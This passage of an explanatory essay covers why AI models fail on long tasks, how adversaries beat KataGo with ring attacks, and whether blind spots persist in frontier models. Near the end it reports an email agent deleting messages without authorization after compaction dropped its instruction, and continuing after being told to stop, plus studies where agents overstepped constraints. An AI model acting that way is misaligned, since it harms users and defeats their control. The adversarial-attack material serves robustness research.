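The chance of an error rose as the task went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced a model's earlier answers with invented ones that contained a chosen share of errors, then measured its accuracy on turn 100. With an error-free history, the smaller models were still less accurate than on their first turn, so length alone reduced their accuracy somewhat, while models with more than 200 billion parameters, including Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were almost perfect. But both the smaller and the larger models became less accurate as the share of errors in the history rose. They call this effect self-conditioning,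 and suggest that a model trained to produce plausible continuations of a text will follow a history full of errors with more errors.

Scale removed one cause of the decline, at least up to 100 turns, but not the other. Each error made later ones more likely, so errors in this task were not independent either.

Written reasoning removed the second cause. With reasoning switched on, Qwen3 models were equally accurate on turn 100 whether their earlier answers were all correct or all wrong. Training that rewards correct answers may have weakened their tendency to continue a pattern. These models also drop their reasoning from earlier turns, which may help them handle each turn independently. A Gemma model without reasoning also did better when it was shown only its most recent turns, because the latest total contains everything the next step needs. Instructions to recheck earlier work helped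 less. Gemma 3 models improved at first but filled their context windows sooner, and Qwen3 models made arithmetic mistakes while checking.

Reasoning also let models complete many more steps in one turn. Without it, even the trillion-parameter Kimi K2 could not reliably add more than six looked-up numbers at once. With it, GPT-5 added 2,176 numbers at 80% success, Claude Sonnet 4 added 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro added 120. If GPT-5's errors were independent, it would have made about one per 10,000 steps.

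Self-conditioning seems to matter outside this artificial task. Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures of AI agents, which are models that act through tools over many turns. They judged that 20% to 48% of the failures resembled self-conditioning, depending on the test, although it is often debatable which step was the mistake.

### How long a task current models can complete

METR defines a model's 50% horizon as the task length, in human working time, at which a curve fitted to the model's results predicts success half the time. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) gives a horizon of 4 minutes for GPT-4, and Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) gives about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Cotra, who works at METR, warns against taking the 12-hour figure literally. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours because the tests had few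 tasks long enough to challenge the model.

METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) presents measurements from a new suite that includes much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a work week, presumably at METR's usual 50% success rate. The length of the tasks that models can complete is doubling about every 3.6 months.

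Horizons are much shorter at 80% success than at 50%. According to figures collected in *tdko's Shortform* on LessWrong (tdo, 2025), GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, compared with 1 hour 32 minutes and 20 minutes for its predecessor, o3. The 80% figure is less trustworthy because METR fits a curve with only two parameters. If a model starts to solve a few very long tasks, the curve flattens, and the 80% horizon can shrink even though the model has become no worse at short tasks.

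METR expects errors in the human times to lower the 80% horizons and to raise the 50% horizons of the strongest models. One correction would cut those 50% horizons by about 30%, but METR cannot rule out a cut of anywhere from 0% to 60%. These errors affect the trend less than the individual figures. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler carried the uncertainty in human times through the whole calculation, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

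METR also measures horizons on unusually tidy tasks, which are self-contained and can be scored by a program. It has found that agents do worse on messier tasks and when people judge the result as a whole. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from models' general benchmark scores with data on research inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as the one OpenAI observed in its own work, and 41 times as long as Google's. METR did not measure the extrapolated horizons directly, but a gap that large makes it risky to rely on benchmark horizons for ordinary projects.

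### Whether the failure rate stays constant during a task

The compounding formula can be applied to human time as well. Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of work, as measured by the time a person would need. Its 50% horizon is then a half-life, like that of a radioactive substance. For a horizon *h*, success on a task of length *t* is

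success = 2^(−*t*/*h*)

The 80% horizon would be about a third of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon would be about 1/69 of it. An agent with a half-life of 40 hours would have a 99% horizon of 35 minutes. If horizons double every 3.6 months, the 99% horizon would reach 40 hours about 22 months after the 50% horizon did.

The half-life formula predicts an 80% horizon of 44 minutes for GPT-5, but METR found 25 minutes. Success therefore falls faster on short tasks than the formula implies, and more slowly on long ones. Later analyses took this as a sign that agents become less likely to fail as a task proceeds, and Ord agreed in 2026. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that the success curve cannot support that conclusion.

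Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of getting through each hour without failing on half of all tasks, and a 50% chance on the other half. Average success is 70% on one-hour tasks, 53% on two-hour tasks, 43% on three-hour tasks and 36% on four-hour tasks. Success on two-hour tasks is 76% of success on one-hour tasks, and the next two ratios are 81% and 84%. The agent appears to become more reliable with time because it tends to fail the hard tasks earlier, which leaves a growing share of easy tasks among the successes, but its hourly failure rate on any given task never changes.

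Repeated runs can help show whether an agent's failure rate stays constant or rises during a task. If the rate is constant, succeeding twice on the same task is as likely as succeeding once on a task twice as long, because the total risk of failure is the same. If the rate rises, a single task with the same total risk will be less than twice as long. In METR's newer data, it was only about 1.4 times as long for the median frontier model, which points to a rising rate.

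This evidence is uneven. In the newer data, Zhao had enough runs from separate batches to test five frontier models. Given the method's other assumptions, the results for three of them ruled out a constant or falling average rate. In an older release, the results for all five frontier models ruled it out. But when Zhao used every pair of runs and kept only newer tasks on which METR had timed people, the results didn't rule it out for any of the ten frontier models.

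The comparison also assumes that the first hour of a ten-hour task is as easy as a one-hour task. Zhao tested a version of this assumption on chains of arithmetic, in which each value comes from the one before:

*x*_*k* = *a*_*k* × *x*_(*k*−1) + *b*_*k*

The prompt listed all the *a*'s and *b*'s. Each 48-step problem began with the same 24 steps as a matching 24-step problem. With written reasoning, Qwen3-8B got those 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the problem ended there, but in only 573 of 800 when it continued to step 48. The result held on three new sets of problems. On a second model, gpt-oss-20b, accuracy on the first 48 steps was 31.5 percentage points lower when the problem had 96 steps instead of 48.

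So the error rate per step depended on the length of the whole task, which the compounding formula does not allow for. In Qwen3-8B, most of the loss came from the longer lists of coefficients, although these added only 144 tokens to the prompt. In gpt-oss-20b, about half of it did.

Zhao then gave Qwen3-8B steps 25 to 48 as a new problem, starting from the correct 24th value. Errors fell to the level of an ordinary 24-step problem. The later steps were evidently no harder in themselves, so splitting the task could restore accuracy if something supplied a correct value at the split.

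### Shorter reasoning in longer contexts

A long context can also reduce how much a model reasons. In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) placed a long, unrelated passage from Shakespeare's plays before each of 400 olympiad mathematics problems. In the reasoning they inspected, the models dismissed such text in a phrase or two.

| Model | Accuracy, problem alone | Accuracy after Shakespeare | Reasoning tokens, problem alone | Reasoning tokens after Shakespeare |
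|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.5% | 67.8% | 28,771 | 16,415 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.7% | 67.0% | 9,240 | 6,252 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 73.8% | 64.0% | 24,180 | 11,876 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 82.8% | 80.3% | 23,090 | 19,879 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 74.8% | 70.8% | 29,615 | 23,380 |

When irrelevant text came before a problem, the reasoning that Qwen3-32B left out was mostly checking. On easier mathematics problems, it used 12% fewer tokens to reach its first candidate answer, but 36% fewer after that. Rodionov and colleagues then cut the last 64 tokens from reasoning that was nearly finished and let the model continue. It ended its reasoning within the next 64 tokens 21% of the time with no added text, and 46% of the time with 16,000 irrelevant tokens in front. The reasoning before the cut was identical in both cases, so the added text itself made the model stop sooner.

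Shorter reasoning did not always reduce accuracy much. The largest cut, 74%, occurred when Gemini 3 Flash answered science questions as the second turn of a conversation, and its accuracy fell by less than one point. In two models examined more closely, accuracy fell mostly on medium and hard problems. New prompts and extra training did little to make models more robust.

This effect cannot explain Zhao's result, because Qwen3-8B wrote more reasoning per step on the longer chains (195 tokens, compared with 144 on the shorter ones). So a long task can go wrong whether a model stops checking early or keeps working at length.

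### Working in short pieces

A model may still complete a task far beyond its reliable range if every part of the task lies within that range. Written reasoning is the simplest way to arrange this. In the parcel puzzle, a model can write down where each link leads, so that the next step needs only the latest line and one of the original statements, although the record grows with each step.

In summarized reasoning, a model writes for a while, condenses its progress into a summary, and continues from the summary alone, which keeps its written reasoning from accumulating. In *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (May 2026), Brösamle and Eckstein proved that the depth and width of their constructed networks grow with the logarithm of the number of steps in the computation when the reasoning is not summarized, but with the logarithm of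 the memory used at any one time when it is. For example, a search might take a billion steps but never need more than a thousand symbols of memory, so the context would stay proportional to those thousand symbols however long the search ran.

They also trained small transformers to solve Sudokus by trying a number, continuing until it led to a contradiction, and backtracking. With summaries, small models reliably solved very hard puzzles. Models of the same size that kept the whole record failed beyond a certain context length. Larger models failed at a longer length, whereas summaries avoided the failure by keeping the context short. Sudoku suits this method because the solver needs to remember only the grid and the list of untried guesses. In a less orderly task, a model has to judge what will matter later, and it can't recover a crucial detail that its summary omits.

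According to OpenAI, repeated summaries can leave out why a fix failed or how a component behaves. To work around this, OpenAI introduced an experimental feature in Codex, its coding tool, that lets GPT-6 Astra keep notes from one context window to the next and search earlier windows for test results or requirements missing from those notes. Astra can then search millions of tokens and read only a short passage, but it still has to detect that something is missing and search for the right thing.

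Recursive calls apply the same idea to a long input. In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) stored the text outside the model's context and let the model write programs to search it, split it and pass the pieces to new language model calls. The system handled inputs up to about a hundred times longer than the context window. On a task that required finding every pair of entries that met a condition, GPT-5 scored below 0.1% when it read the text directly and 58% with recursive calls.

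This works only if the question divides into parts whose answers are short enough to combine. If one call reads a contract's definitions and another reads a clause that uses them, the second will misread the clause unless it receives the relevant definitions from the first. The system must therefore find such connections before it can divide the work correctly.

Even if each step of a long task is short and reliable, a million steps give a million chances to fail. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson and colleagues (2025) addressed this by using voting to choose each step. Their task was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs. With 20 disks, the puzzle takes 1,048,575 moves, and their system made all of them correctly. Each call to a small model supplied the current position, the previous move and a general strategy, and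 the model returned the next move. The system repeated the call until one answer led the others by a set number of votes, *k*.

The arithmetic shows why a small lead is enough. Suppose that calls are independent, each is wrong with probability *e*, and all wrong calls give the same wrong answer. The wrong answer then wins the vote with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − *e*)/*e*)^*k*)

With *e* = 1%, a lead of three votes cuts the error rate to about one in a million, which gives a 34% chance of completing the puzzle. A lead of four cuts it to about one in 100 million and raises that chance to 99%. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

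The Tower of Hanoi is close to ideal for this method because the strategy is known in advance, the current position contains all the information needed to choose the next move, and answers can be compared exactly. Debugging a large program has none of these advantages, although automated tests can sometimes replace the vote.

Voting also works only if errors differ from one call to the next. When Sinha and colleagues took a majority vote at each turn of their addition task, Gemma 3 12B improved only slightly, perhaps because all the votes came from the same model reading the same flawed history. If a model is wrong more often than right at some step, extra votes make the result worse. For example, if voting continues until one answer leads by four votes, a 60% error rate at that step rises to about 84%.

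## A case in Go: programs that misjudge encircling groups

The best Go programs are stronger than any human, yet they can lose a large ring of stones that they rate as safe. Developers have tried to repair this weakness with new training data and different networks, and researchers have then attacked the repaired programs again. Few other failures have been measured so often before and after a repair.

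### The rules that matter

Two players take turns placing stones on the points of a 19-by-19 grid. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A lone stone in the middle of the board has four liberties, and two touching stones have six. A player captures a group by filling its last liberty.

An eye is an empty point that a group encloses. An enemy stone placed there would have no liberties, so the opponent can fill an eye only as the last move of a capture. A group with two eyes is safe because the opponent cannot fill both at once. A surrounded group without two eyes survives only if it captures some of the stones around it first. The side with more liberties usually wins this race to capture, so a miscount can decide the game.

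KataGo, an open-source program by David Wu, has a neural network that suggests moves and estimates each side's chance of winning. The network learns from games that KataGo plays against itself. To choose a move, KataGo searches through sequences of moves and applies the network to the positions they reach. The number of visits measures how much it searches before each move. Estimates of how many visits KataGo needs to be superhuman range from 64 to 512.

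### How a weak opponent wins

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat KataGo. It played against a frozen copy of KataGo, learned only from its own moves, and used KataGo's network to predict the replies. The first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too early, ending the game while KataGo was behind. The researchers blocked this with a fixed rule and trained a second adversary, which found the ring attack.

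The adversary builds a small group and lets KataGo surround it with stones that eventually join into a ring. Meanwhile, the adversary surrounds the ring from outside and fills its liberties. KataGo could usually save the ring with a few timely moves, but it plays elsewhere until it is too late.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games won by the ring adversary |
|---|---|
| No search | 100% |
| 2,048 | 77.6% |
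| 4,096 | 97% |
| 10 million | 72% |

The last two results come from adversaries that trained for longer. The figure for 4,096 visits appears in the follow-up study by Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2025), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*

Human amateurs easily beat the adversary, so its wins come from a specific weakness in KataGo. Even Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked human, had a two-stone head start when he beat KataGo two games to one in July 2026, according to 강 (2026), in *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*. But people using the ring attack have beaten KataGo after giving *it* a nine-stone head start, as a poster noted in the forum thread *Ars Technica article about go*.

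Other programs have the weakness too. In the discussion of *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*, a 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, a member of the research team reported that the adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, without training against either. These rates are low, but a human would need to be among the world's top 250 or so to win 3.5% of games against the top-ranked player. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, also beat Leela Zero using the attack by hand. Wu tried ring positions on Leela Zero, ELF and a third program, and all three badly misjudged them.

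### Slow-growing receptive fields

All of these programs used convolutional networks, so convolution was an early suspected cause. In the same discussion, the writer Gwern suggested that such a network might be unable to recognize large circles in general because its receptive field grows too slowly. Training could still teach it to avoid circles in the top left corner, but the adversary would then switch to the top right, and the network would forget the first lesson while learning the second. Elsewhere, Gwern compared such repairs to squeezing a balloon, because they would only move the weakness.

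But distance cannot be the whole cause. The KataGo network that Wang and colleagues attacked had 40 blocks, most with two three-by-three convolutions, so it had far more than the 18 layers needed to span the board. KataGo also has components that gather information from the whole board within a single layer, as Wu explains in Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, an undated interview. The theoretical receptive field therefore covered the entire board. The effective field could still have been narrower, so this argument does not rule out every version of Gwern's idea.

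Wu's own experiments are harder to reconcile with it. Wu took positions that KataGo misjudged and edited them so that the surrounding stones no longer formed a closed loop. The inner group stayed trapped, because two diagonally placed stones can block an escape without being connected to each other, but the error consistently disappeared. The edits barely changed the distances between the important stones, so the closed loop seems to matter much more than distance.

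### Counting liberties around a loop

Wu proposed that the network counts liberties by passing messages along connected stones. At each layer, a stone receives a count from its neighbour on one side, adds its own liberties and passes the total to its neighbour on the other. Counts travel in both directions, and each stone adds up the counts it receives.

In a line of 24 stones with three liberties in total, the messages stop at the ends, so every stone reaches a count of three and stays there. If the ends are joined to make a ring, the messages have nowhere to stop and keep going around. For a stone with no liberties next to it or next to the stone directly opposite, the count is correctly three after 12 layers, when the messages from the two directions have together covered the ring once. The count is six after 24 layers, when the messages from each direction have gone all the way around,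 and twelve after 48. If the attacking stones have seven liberties, the ring is losing the race, but a count of twelve makes it appear to be winning easily.

Wu pointed out in an *Ars Technica* article about Go that the same error could affect eyes. A program could count a ring's only eye twice and mistakenly judge that the ring has the two eyes that make a group safe.

In this simplified version, extra depth makes the error worse, because every 24 additional layers add another six imaginary liberties. Real networks learn separate weights for each layer, so training could make the counting stop in time. But a correct method for rings of every size must track which liberties it has already counted, which takes more of the network's capacity. The simple method works on any group whose stones branch like a tree. Wu estimated that large rings not already safe for another reason occur in fewer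 than 0.1% of games, so training does little to push the network toward a better method. Small loops, such as the stones around a single eye, are common and cause no trouble.

The maze networks that left loops in their answers had also learned a rule that is correct on trees and wrong on loops. Researchers identified that rule from the networks' outputs, but nobody appears to have done the same for KataGo. Wu was more than 70% confident that convolution and scarce data together explain the failure, even if the details turn out differently. The experiments with broken loops fit this account well, but they would also fit other rules that fail on rings.

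In the Go Magic interview, Wu mentions another rule of thumb that fails on loops. Players often judge whether an eye is real by how many of its four diagonal neighbours the opponent controls. If a group forms a loop, two eyes that look false by this test can still keep it alive. This rule makes a living loop look dead, whereas the adversary exploits loops that look safer than they are, so a network may misjudge loops in both directions.

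### Too little variety in self-play

A program that trains against itself seldom has its rings attacked, because both sides evaluate a vulnerable ring as safe. The training data therefore contain few games in which a ring's owner loses because of it. Tseng and colleagues suggest that playing only one opponent, identical in strength and reasoning, may discourage exploration and leave a program stuck with a poor way of judging groups.

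This explanation is compatible with Wu's. Self-play would explain why corrective examples are so rare, and message passing would explain what the network learns without them. The two explanations differ mainly in what they predict about repairs. A different kind of network trained by self-play should avoid the failure if convolution is necessary for it, but should still fail if self-play is enough to cause it.

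### Networks that can connect the whole board

The team behind the attack first tried convolutional networks with larger kernels, and the problem did not improve. The researchers cautioned that they had trained these networks on KataGo's old games instead of new self-play, and that a network with large kernels may still prefer local patterns even though it has less need for them. Gwern had not expected larger kernels to help, so the result did little to settle the question.

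Tseng and colleagues ran a better test by training a 16-layer vision transformer, which uses attention instead of convolution, entirely on games it played against itself. They estimated that it reached the level of the best human players at 32,768 visits, and it won two of three games against professionals. Before this experiment, Wu had said that a transformer might do better or worse than a convolutional network.

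The original adversary, which had trained only against KataGo, won 2.5% of its games against the transformer at 512 visits. After further training against the transformer, it won 78% at 65,536 visits. The transformer misjudged rings even on 11-by-11 boards, so the failure requires neither convolution nor a large board. Gwern accepted that the suspicion about convolution looked wrong. Tseng and colleagues do not rule out that a much deeper transformer would avoid the problem.

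*Adversarial policies in Go*, the team's website, describes one of these games. The adversary claimed the centre on move 17 and completed its inner group by move 49. The transformer's ring closed around that group on move 248. By move 283 the transformer could no longer save the ring, and the adversary captured it 52 moves later, on move 335.

That delay helps explain why so much search did not prevent the loss. If a program considered only three moves at every turn, 65,536 visits would cover all sequences to a depth of about ten moves, and ten million visits would cover fewer than fifteen. Real searches follow promising lines much further, but the same network that rates the ring as safe also guides the choice of lines and evaluates the resulting positions. Search corrects the error only when it gets close enough to the capture for the network to rate the ring as at risk.

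One of the professional games also supports the self-play explanation. Ryan Li beat the transformer after steering the opening into a complicated corner pattern called the flying dagger, but lost the rematch, in which Li agreed to avoid the pattern. Earlier Go programs had the same weakness, and KataGo's developers fixed it by adding hand-made positions to the training data. The transformer was trained without such positions and appears to have developed the same weakness, despite its different architecture.

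### A mixed network that resisted the old attack

In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues had more success with ResTNet, which alternates between convolutional and attention blocks. They compared a ten-block version with an ordinary ten-block convolutional network, both trained on a million games between strong human players. They then took positions with a ring already on the board from 24 games between the ring adversary and KataGo, and had each network play from every position 30 times.

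| Measure | Convolutional network | ResTNet |
|---|---|---|
| Games lost to the ring adversary | 70.44% | 23.91% |
| Error in judging who owns the ring | 2.58 | 1.07 |
| Accuracy at predicting ladders | 59.15% | 80.01% |

The ownership error is an average squared difference, with ownership measured on a scale from −1 to 1. A fully confident wrong answer scores 4, and an answer of zero, which favours neither side, scores 1. ResTNet's average of 1.07 is a large improvement, but it is still slightly worse than always answering zero. The last row suggests that attention also helped with ladders, which are zigzag chases that can cross the whole board and need not involve a ring.

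The convolutional network's ten blocks contain 20 layers, which give it a theoretical receptive field 41 points wide, enough to connect any two points on the board. ResTNet's advantage must therefore come from making those connections easier to use, or from some other benefit of attention.

The main reason to doubt that the repair would last is that Ju and colleagues did not retrain the adversary against ResTNet. The vision transformer also did well against an adversary that had not trained against it, then lost most of its games to one that had. ResTNet had to deal with rings already on the board, whereas the adversary had to build its rings from scratch against the transformer. Still, ResTNet's 23.91% is best read as its loss rate against an attack that was not adapted to it. ResTNet was also trained on human games, so it is unclear whether a mixed network trained by self-play would do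 as well.

### Training on rings

In December 2022, Wu began starting 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games from positions with rings. The share later rose to a few tenths of a percent. Within two months of the increase, KataGo's evaluations of many ring positions had changed dramatically, and the original adversary no longer won any games.

New adversaries soon succeeded. The researchers made them by continuing to train earlier adversaries against the repaired networks.

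| KataGo network | Wins by a newly trained adversary, 4,096 visits | Wins, 65,536 visits |
|---|---|---|
| 2022, before the repair | 97% | – |
| May 2023 | 47% | – |
| December 2023 | 65% | 27% |
| May 2024 | – | 56% |

The figures for December 2023 come from *Adversarial policies in Go* and the others from Tseng and colleagues. Each adversary had a different amount and kind of training, so the figures are not evidence that KataGo became weaker after May 2023. In February 2024 Wu added positions from the latest attacks to KataGo's training data, yet the next adversary still won 56% of its games against the May 2024 network, using a larger, more elongated ring.

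Tseng and colleagues also tried a more systematic repair. They trained KataGo against the ring adversary, trained the adversary against the improved KataGo, and repeated the cycle nine times. In each round of KataGo's training, 18% of its games were against the latest adversary and the rest were self-play. At 65,536 visits, the final KataGo still lost 42% of its games against the last adversary, which had been trained with 26% as much computation.

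All nine of these adversaries used rings, but they differed in the size and position of the ring and in the shape of the group inside it. The last one tended to use a very small inner group. To human players these are minor variations that call for much the same defence, but what KataGo learned about one did not reliably carry over to the next.

Wu attributes this to the number of combinations. A ring can be large or small, with a big eye, a small eye or none. The group inside can be alive, dead or undecided. Each group can have many liberties or few, and the groups may share some of them. If ten such features had three possible values each, there would be 59,049 kinds of position. Self-play explores similar variety in ordinary fights because they happen constantly, but it rarely explores fights involving rings.

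### What the repairs achieved

The repaired programs were harder to beat when they searched more. Tseng and colleagues trained another adversary against the program from the ninth round, starting from an early version of the original attack. It needed about 500 days of computing on a single graphics processor to win more than 60% of games at 256 visits, less than the original adversary had needed against the unrepaired KataGo. It later won 81% at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096, and its progress had stalled after about 1,400 processor-days. The original adversary had quickly learned to win at higher levels of search.

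Defending against any one known attack also took little computation. Over the nine rounds, training the adversaries took 18 times as much computation as training the defenders. Tseng and colleagues therefore think that a large enough collection of attacks might make a Go program fully robust, if someone found a way to produce them with less computation. They also suggest training against a varied population of opponents, which would address the self-play explanation directly.

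By the time of the Go Magic interview, KataGo correctly judged the vast majority of ring positions it had once misjudged. Wu considered the underlying problem unsolved, however, because the network would still misjudge some combination of a large enough ring and other unusual features. Humans usually grasp the idea after a few examples, whereas the network seems to need examples of nearly every variation.

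KataGo's developers released transformer-based networks in 2026. *Transformers are here*, an announcement from the Go analysis service AI Sensei, reports stronger analysis at about the same speed and fewer misreadings of complicated fights. It does not mention rings, and nobody appears to have published a test of the new networks against a freshly trained adversary. ResTNet's results give some reason to expect the new networks to judge familiar rings better, but the vision transformer's losses are a reason not to assume that attention has removed the weakness.

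### A weakness only a few moves deep

Another adversary beat the December 2023 network without using a ring. It won 91% of games at 512 visits after training with 6% as much computation as KataGo.

This attack depends on superko, a rule that forbids moves that recreate an earlier board position. In a common pattern, a player sacrifices two stones, the opponent captures them, and the player immediately recaptures one stone. The adversary arranges the board so that this recapture would repeat an earlier position. KataGo sacrifices the two stones anyway and cannot recapture, which brings one of the adversary's dead groups back to life.

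The whole mistake takes two or three moves in one small area. Wu found that the network's outputs in these positions did not change when the superko rule changed, although its input includes which moves the rule forbids. The rule affects almost no ordinary positions, and the same pattern is usually harmless, so the network had probably learned to ignore the exception. More search reduced this error faster than it reduced the ring error, presumably because the search needs to look only a few moves ahead.

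The gift attack shows that a rare exception to a good rule can create a blind spot at any distance. It does not show that the ring repair moved the weakness elsewhere, because Tseng and colleagues do not report how KataGo handled these positions before the repair. The network's failure to account for superko has no obvious connection with rings and may well predate the repair.

### Which sense of "moved" fits

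The ring failure moved to greater distances in some cases but not in others. The larger ring used against the May 2024 network is consistent with such a move, as is Wu's remark about large enough rings. But the last adversary in the nine-round experiment relied on a small inner group, and the vision transformer failed on 11-by-11 boards.

The evidence also counts against the strict form of the balloon comparison, in which pressing on one part makes another part bulge. Under Gwern's story about the corners, a network should forget old defences as it learns new ones. But in the nine-round experiment, with at least 16 visits, the final program usually beat all eight earlier adversaries. The last adversary also beat every earlier version of the program, so the weakness it exploited had probably existed all along. The repairs seem to have removed some failures and left others in place.

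Ordinary training may come closer to moving the weakness. Wang and colleagues found that an adversary trained against an early version of KataGo did poorly against later versions, and that an adversary trained against the latest version did poorly against the early one. They concluded that different versions have their own vulnerabilities. But Wu observed that the ring adversary tends to memorize sequences that work on a particular opponent, so two versions could share a weakness that takes different moves to expose in each.

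The failure did move, in two ways that have little to do with distance. It now occurs in rarer positions, and an adversary needs more computation to exploit it against a program that searches deeply. Current versions of KataGo might pass almost any practical test of reliability on positions drawn from ordinary games, but the May 2024 network still lost more than half its games when an adversary chose the positions, even with enough search to play far beyond human strength.

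None of these experiments isolates the effect of depth. The vision transformer had fewer layers than KataGo and a different architecture, and the two networks in the ResTNet comparison had the same number of blocks. A direct test would be to train shallow and deep versions of one network on the same games, then train a new adversary against each with the same amount of computation.

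## Whether exploitable blind spots persist in frontier models

Tseng and colleagues concluded from their Go experiments that better average play and straightforward defences may not be enough to make AI systems robust. The idea of a reliable range suggests a stronger argument, which would apply to models of every size:

1. Every model has inputs beyond its reliable range.
2. The deployed system accepts some of these inputs.
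3. An adversary can find them at a tolerable cost.
4. The system does not notice that it is out of range.

Therefore exploitable blind spots persist at any scale.

The conclusion doesn't quite follow from the premises. On inputs beyond the range where a model is 99% accurate, it may still be 95% accurate, which is of little use to an adversary. An adversary needs errors that cluster, as DeepSeek-V4-Pro's did when it rejected 97 of 100 provable statements. The conclusion also covers models "at any scale", so every premise must hold for models that nobody has built yet. But researchers can test an objection to each premise, and recent models provide some evidence on most of these objections.

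### Ranges that cover the whole context window

If inputs could be any length, the theory of fixed-depth networks would make it nearly certain that every model has inputs beyond its range. But real inputs must fit in the context window, and on some tasks the range now seems to cover all or most of it. For example, GPT-6 Astra scored 96.3% on MRCR conversations of up to a million tokens. In *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash gave the right answer with the right evidence in every single-fact test, in texts of up to a million characters (roughly 250,000 tokens). GPT-5 scored 94% at that length.

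These successes are narrow, since even the models that did very well with one fact lost more accuracy when they had to combine several. The format of a text can also matter. In *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026), five models recalled 98% to 100% of the requested information in every format at all tested lengths up to 64,000 tokens. At 128,000 tokens, Claude Haiku recalled 87% from prose or a table but only 38% from a plain format. A developer who had tested only prose would have greatly overestimated the model's recall from the plain format at that length.

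Unreliable answers also occur on questions that take little reasoning. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) groups questions into families of variants. GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 each got every family right at least once. But GPT-6.2 Astra got all variants right in only 92.4% of families, GPT-6 Astra in 83.4% and Fable 5.2 in 73.7%. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged about 200 tokens of reasoning per question, so its errors can hardly come from long chains of steps. The gaps are closing quickly, since Fable 5.2's predecessor got all variants right in only 49.7% of families.

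The argument may therefore not apply to a system that does one job to a stated accuracy, such as finding single facts in documents of limited length. It is much more likely to apply to a general-purpose model, which would need that accuracy on every task, format and wording that fits in its context window.

### Limits on what the system accepts

A developer who knows the input length at which a model becomes unreliable could reject anything longer, because a program can count tokens before the model reads them. Limits on the number of dependent steps or how scattered the evidence is would be harder to enforce, because both are hard to measure without working through the question. Two language models agreed on the number of steps for only 66% of the LURCH questions.

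When a session nears the context limit, long-running agents usually replace the earlier part with a summary instead of refusing the input. This process, called compaction, makes the input fit, but the summary may leave out something important.

In February 2026 Summer Yue, a director of alignment research at Meta, reported such a case. She had connected her email to OpenClaw, an AI agent that can run commands on a user's computer, and asked it to suggest what to archive or delete. According to the post that Willison reproduced, she added "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and she said the agent then lost the instruction and began deleting emails. She told it to stop three times in three minutes from her phone, then ran to the computer to halt it.

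Fortune (2026) and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* also describe the case, but they rely on Yue's account, so the diagnosis is hers. In Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she says she had earlier deleted every "be proactive" instruction she could find and did not yet know whether she had missed one. Losing the original instruction also cannot explain why the agent kept going after she told it to stop.

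*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026) recreated the situation with the open model gpt-oss-120b. In 100 sessions, the agent never deleted an email before compaction. Afterward, a scripted message told it to continue but did not authorize any deletions, and it deleted emails in 30 sessions. The instruction was missing from 75 of the 100 summaries. The agent deleted emails in 28 of those 75 sessions (37%), compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) where the summary kept the instruction. This is good evidence that compaction can cause what Yue described.

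Across a wider set of tests, the systems that Wang and colleagues examined kept only 17% of such side instructions on average. The loss was worse for longer texts. On one set of conversations, the better summarizers kept about 90% of instructions when they compacted 10,000 tokens, but fewer as the text grew to 100,000.

Summaries seem especially likely to drop prohibitions. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) examined 44 real coding sessions and found that the next summary dropped 36.8% of instructions about what not to do or touch, but only 6.2% of the features users had asked for. A summary can leave out a prohibition and still look complete, because the agent doesn't need it to make progress.

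In *The Missing Boundary* (2026), agents overstepped their authority in none of the runs when the compaction summary kept the constraints, and in 87% when it omitted them. Wang and colleagues preserved more than 90% of instructions by storing them separately and adding them back after each summary. Neither remedy requires a larger model. But having the instruction in context may not be enough, since the email agent still deleted messages in 13 of 100 sessions when the user restated the instruction after compaction.

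Nobody attacked Yue's agent, so the case provides no evidence of how much effort an adversary would need. It does show how a system can accept a task too large for it without alerting the user that anything has changed.

### The cost of finding a failure

A blind spot is not worth finding if the search would cost an attacker more than they could earn by exploiting it. The Go repairs made some attacks more expensive, and larger language models might also be more expensive to attack. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, tested this on two model families with 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters. In most of the tasks, the model had to classify a text, for example as spam or not.

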